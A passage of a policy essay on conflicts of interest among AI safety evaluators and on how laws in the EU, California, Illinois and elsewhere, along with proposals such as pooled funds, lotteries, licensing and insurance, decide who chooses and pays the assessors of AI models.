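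Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR disclosed the talks but could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR's report on rogue deployments covered OpenAI and credited someone who had recently left the company, but the checklist didn't mention this. A co-author of Transluce's report on mental health, which tested GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

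None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. METR reached a worrying conclusion about Anthropic in its November report despite the job talks. A former employee may also be biased against an old employer, so a rule about recent jobs would help catch unfair criticism as well as leniency. The drawback is that few people understand how these companies work without having worked for one.

METR is funded by donations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of new OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, whereas METR tested several DeepSeek models without the developer's involvement. A developer can therefore punish METR by not inviting it back, even if it doesn't pay METR. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't remove this kind of pressure.

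Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. The chief executive of one forum member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organizations are among OpenAI's four assessors, so their verdicts may be less independent of each other than they look.

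Under the conflict test in METR's own policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks the whole network fails that test, and asks how people would react if the companies sold oil or tobacco. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but says he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions.

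Bak-Coleman documents ties but no slanted verdicts, so his evidence shows only the appearance of bias. The ties could also favor different conclusions. A donor with shares in an AI company benefits from a reassuring report, while a charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may be more receptive to an alarming one. Bak-Coleman isn't neutral about the risk of catastrophe either, since he calls warnings that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims".

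For-profit evaluators have more direct financial interests. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to please it, though the refusal suggests a sale isn't Goodfire's main aim. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds that stake, one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by OpenAI's closest rival, which would gain from bad news about OpenAI.

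AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would still let it do the assessment. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

Goodfire may not be acting as an independent assessor. OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work, according to ITPro, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Helping a company debug its models can make them safer, but an evaluator that later judges those models will partly be judging its own work.

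Accenture has the clearest conflict with the forum's conditions, which rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Its AI business, Faculty, is negotiating with Anthropic to test models and assess whether they behave as intended, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. Anthropic's own criteria for embedded evaluators exclude anyone who owns its shares or depends on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it is too large to depend on one partner, which would satisfy Anthropic's criteria, but the forum's conditions would still exclude it because of its other business with Anthropic.

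Large firms like Accenture could, however, supply many more people than a donor-funded group. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Embedding teams at every leading developer would cost much more than six-person pilots, and the companies being assessed can most easily afford it.

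## Laws and proposals on who chooses and pays the assessor

Embedded evaluators work under contracts that developers were free to refuse. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules for outside assessments, but these rules nearly always let the developer choose and pay the assessor.

| Law or agreement | Status | Who classifies? | Who checks, and who chooses and pays the checker? | What can follow a false label? |
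|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force since August 2024, but main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider, using categories in the law | Usually the provider itself; for some systems, an approved body that the provider chooses and pays | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The law presumes "systemic risk" above a computing threshold, and the Commission decides disputes | The provider and evaluators it chooses; the Commission can also run its own evaluation | The same maximum fine; restriction or recall |
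| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | No compulsory outside check | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | No compulsory outside check | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits from January 2028 | The developer | A yearly auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
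| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026; main steps due in 2027 | The developer | A voluntary auditor that the developer chooses and may pay | The auditor can lose its official status |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law | The developer | A licensed verifier that the developer would choose and pay | The verifier would report to federal overseers |
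| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | The company | An outside auditor, with no binding rule on who chooses or pays | No penalty under the accord |

### Self-assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act lists some uses of AI as "high-risk", such as choosing whom to hire or deciding who gets a loan. The provider, usually the company selling the system, decides whether its product belongs on the list. It may also conclude that a listed product poses no significant risk, as long as it records its reasons. For most listed uses, the provider then certifies its own product. A company can therefore avoid the cost of the high-risk label by reading the categories narrowly, unless a regulator checks and disagrees.

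Some systems must be checked by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. This applies to biometric identification systems unless the company selling them follows official standards, and to many medical devices under older product laws. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. But the provider can choose any approved body and pays for the work, so a lenient one could attract more clients. When biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities need outside assessment, a public supervisor, usually a data protection regulator, takes the notified body's place, and the provider can't choose another.

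The Act classifies general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, partly by a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer may dispute this, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. A developer has much less room to argue about how much computing it used than about whether a target was "hardened", so this rule leaves less room for bias. But it probably produces more honest errors, because the amount of computing is a crude guide to danger.

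The developer still does most of the assessment of those risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the Code specifies when independent assessments are necessary. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or unless they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer makes the comparison and conducts the search, so it has some control over both exceptions.

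The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can order a company to restrict or recall the model. Its power to choose the assessor is the strongest power in any of these laws, because the developer can't veto the choice. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. But the Commission also wants Europe's AI industry to grow, and most leading models come from elsewhere, so it has some reason to be harsher on foreign developers.

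The Act excludes military AI and systems used solely for defence or national security. Illinois similarly excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws therefore leave armed forces to assess their own systems.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither law requires an independent audit. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment. A developer could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses them.

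These laws do make a false label risky. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But someone first has to discover that the label is false. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties in California, although employees can sue over retaliation, and that New York's act expressly bars private lawsuits. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers and on accidents that companies can't hide.

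The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Suppose a false "below threshold" label lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $20 million. If the chance of a $1 million penalty is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000. Other laws, such as those California invokes in its suit against OpenAI, may deter the developer more.

### The first compulsory audit

From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to hire an outside auditor every year if it has yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as unique in requiring this. The bill passed 110–0 in the state's House and 52–5 in its Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

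The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) lets the developer pay the auditor but bars payment that depends on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, this rule would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not from auditing OpenAI. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would count.

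An auditor paid a flat fee still wants next year's contract. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and its penalties apply to developers, not to careless auditors. Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody repeats the auditor's work to check it.

The auditor also has a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe. It must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed its own procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 without deciding whether its staff survey was good evidence. A bold auditor might go further, because the rules it checks include the ban on misleading statements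 about catastrophic risk.

Auditors get access to unredacted documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state normally gets the redacted version too. The officials who can seek a penalty may therefore know less about a danger than the auditor who found it.

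### California's registered auditors

California decided to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a "covered" audit to be registered with the state (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 creates a higher tier of independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the state can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". But SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

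California's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in Illinois. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. This goes further than AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. The framework deems licensed accountants to meet some of the independence requirements, though Moore and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that a professional licence prevents bias.

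California's conflict-of-interest rules apply to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may not count as such an audit, so the rules may not cover some of the evaluators who matter most for safety labels.

SB 813 allows verifiers to take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. It also gives companies a reason to want an audit, because an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). According to Mondaq, courts might treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but the meaning is unclear. A company could consult several verifiers and show a court only the most favorable report, although auditors must keep all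 their reports for ten years and a plaintiff might obtain the others.

An earlier draft offered companies much more. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Dropping the presumption made certificates less valuable to developers, which reduced their incentive both to find a lenient verifier and to submit to an honest audit.

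The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, called the state's plan for verifiers premature even after amendments on 24 August removed a proposed standards commission. It also argued that California would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing. That concern is reasonable, and the final law requires the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. But the association's members would have to pay for future audits. OpenAI supported both bills. It may sincerely want oversight, but it would also benefit if rivals had to undergo checks that it already arranges for itself.

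Governor Gavin Newsom soon decided that the laws were too slow. He brought forward several deadlines and asked for advice on stronger rules in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed nine days after the two bills. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the recommendations that followed on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. If the legislature agrees, it will also have to decide who chooses and pays the testers, because compulsory testing would increase demand for lenient testers as well as good ones.

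### The federal bill and the voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. It grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper (2026) describes. The verifiers would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, which would make it harder for developers to hide bad results. Developers would still select and pay their verifiers. If the bill became law, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent.

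In the White House Accord of September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord sets no legal penalty for signatories that ignore it. OpenAI chose the four assessors whose work it has linked to the accord.

### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the top companies in 2025, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. A contribution of $10 million would cover the computing for 25 investigations like METR's into the Hugging Face attack, at about $400,000 each.

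An assessor could then criticise one developer without losing that developer's fees. But the companies might collectively prefer a lenient fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence from the start. To limit this influence, they propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

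Those safeguards wouldn't stop a company from leaving. If four companies each provided a quarter of the budget, any one of them could cut it by 25% after a bad review. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Illinois already has part of such a system, since it charges large developers for the cost of administering its AI law, but that money pays for the state's work and not for auditors. Even a well-funded assessor would need a legal right of access, because developers could otherwise refuse to let it in.

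### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A regulator could choose the assessor while developers keep paying. Suppose five assessors would wrongly clear a dangerous system 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60% of the time. A developer that knows this and wants clearance would pick the last one, giving the system a 60% chance of passing. If the regulator chooses at random, the chance falls to the average, 26%. The lenient assessor would also no longer win extra business by being lenient.

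Choosing assessors by lottery does not correct leniency that they all share. A regulator that chooses them at its own discretion could improve on a lottery by picking the most competent, but it could also pick ones that share its politics. A government that wanted its domestic industry to look safe, or a foreign model to look dangerous, could achieve this through its choice of assessors, without altering any results.

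Developers can object that the pool of experts is too small and that the assessor drawn might also work for a competitor. Strict conflict rules shrink the pool further. If ten firms are qualified and six have recent ties to a developer, only four can enter the draw for that developer's models. A regulator could combine people from several firms, and Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia where no single organisation has enough expertise. The regulator could also let the developer reject an assessor for a specific conflict but not for being strict. Rules like those in Illinois, which let a developer keep confidential material on its premises, would address some of the concern about secrets reaching a competitor.

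### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business. Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea through a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball and model legislation from the non-profit Fathom. Hadfield also advised on California's November recommendations.

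Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators or agencies and can update their standards faster. A verifier can lose its licence, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary contractor lacks. The institute objects that developers would typically still select and pay the verifier, so the verifier would have a financial incentive to lower its standards. Competition might then favour the most lenient verifier that can keep its licence.

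Licensing works best when the government can see bad outcomes, which is difficult when disasters are rare. If a careless verifier clears 20 dangerous systems a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a visible catastrophe that year, the chance that any of them does so is about 2%. The verifier could therefore stay in business for decades before a catastrophe exposed its carelessness.

The government therefore has to examine the verifier's work without waiting for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw a verifier's accreditation. It could check for missing tests or unsupported conclusions, but it too would need scarce experts, and the industry might try to capture it. The paper's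 many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the certification company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence from a larger auditing industry.

Connecticut is closest to trying this model. Its spring 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, according to the institute. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

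### Making the rater pay for mistakes

The institute's alternative is compulsory liability insurance, which would give the rater a more direct stake in being accurate than any other design, because an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion a year and charges $2 million because it puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1%. If the true chance is 1%, the insurer should expect to pay out $10 million a year, five times what it charges. It therefore has a reason to find the danger before setting the price, and competitors will undercut it if it greatly exaggerates the danger.

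Inspection and insurance have long been linked. Koivula and Tlaie write that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and this association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

Insurers could learn from boiler claims because boilers failed often, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. After ten years without one, an insurer relying only on that record could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 26%. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, so one failure could produce claims from many customers at once. Insurers can respond by refusing to cover AI, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions.

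Insurers could rely on tests and expert judgement as well as past claims, and could charge lower premiums to developers that accept credible assessments. Developers could share the cost of larger accidents as reactor operators do under American nuclear law. Each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute if the damage exceeds it, up to a legal limit. A similar scheme for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another, though they might also protect one another from bad publicity that could raise everyone's premiums.

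The insurer can still lose only as much as its policy covers. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer bears only 1% of the cost. It might work carefully to prevent ordinary data leaks but give little attention to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Like other raters that face liability, it could also be too cautious. Strong liability laws are also essential, since an insurer loses nothing from harm that the developer can't be made to pay for.

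### Testing by the state

A public tester needs no fee from the developer and can handle secrets that no private firm could. In June 2026, the American government took a cautious step toward public testing. Under Trump's executive order, it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is close to the minimum in the evaluators' standard. But the arrangement is voluntary, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains, so a developer can still punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing.

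Compulsory access would remove that threat but leave the government's own military and industrial interests in place. Legislators could give a tester a fixed term, its own budget and a duty to publish, but the cuts at the Pentagon's test office show that creating an office by law does not fully protect it.

Governments also have trouble affording and recruiting experts, because developers can pay far higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that auditing doesn't depend entirely on the state's skill and speed. A government could hire private specialists itself, as the European Commission is allowed to, but it would still have to find specialists who didn't expect a job at the company they were assessing.

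### Grading the assessment itself

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of advanced models. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

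AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the findings. At the lower levels, readers have to trust the company to some extent, however independent the auditor is.

The levels don't change who chooses or pays the auditor. They make it harder for a company to present a few days of testing as a full investigation, which is useful because the word "audit" covers both. But developers would then compete for a high level, and an auditor might award it too generously. Audit firms would also have a financial interest in more thorough audits, whether or not they are needed, because they earn more from AAL-2 than from AAL-1. To limit shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make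 auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

An honest audit can also go out of date. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. A company then couldn't use a favourable report on one model to sell a later version with different safeguards. More frequent audits would cost more, and companies might object to repeatedly opening their systems. The paper suggests automating the checks that change fastest and keeping slower human reviews for matters such as governance.

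### When evidence will arrive

Almost none of these designs has been tried on advanced AI. No AI assessor is yet paid from a pooled fund or assigned clients by lottery, and no insurer has a track record from which to judge how well it can price the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force, so the first evidence from a binding rule may come from Europe. If the Commission evaluates a model that its developer has already assessed, outsiders could compare the two assessments. California is due to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and start its register of auditors by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. These steps will show how many organisations can meet strict conflict-of-interest rules, but not how they judge a client. The first compulsory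 American audits won't begin until January 2028, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Those Illinois audits should produce the first regular series of public reports. If eight developers qualify, three years of audits will yield 24 reports. Researchers could then check whether auditors with few other clients find fewer faults, and whether developers replace auditors who find many. But every developer will choose its own auditor, so the reports can't show what would have happened under a different system. Connecticut could learn more from its pilot by assigning some companies to verifiers at random and letting others choose. If the companies that chose received consistently more favorable verdicts, the state would have direct evidence that the choice of assessor affects the label.
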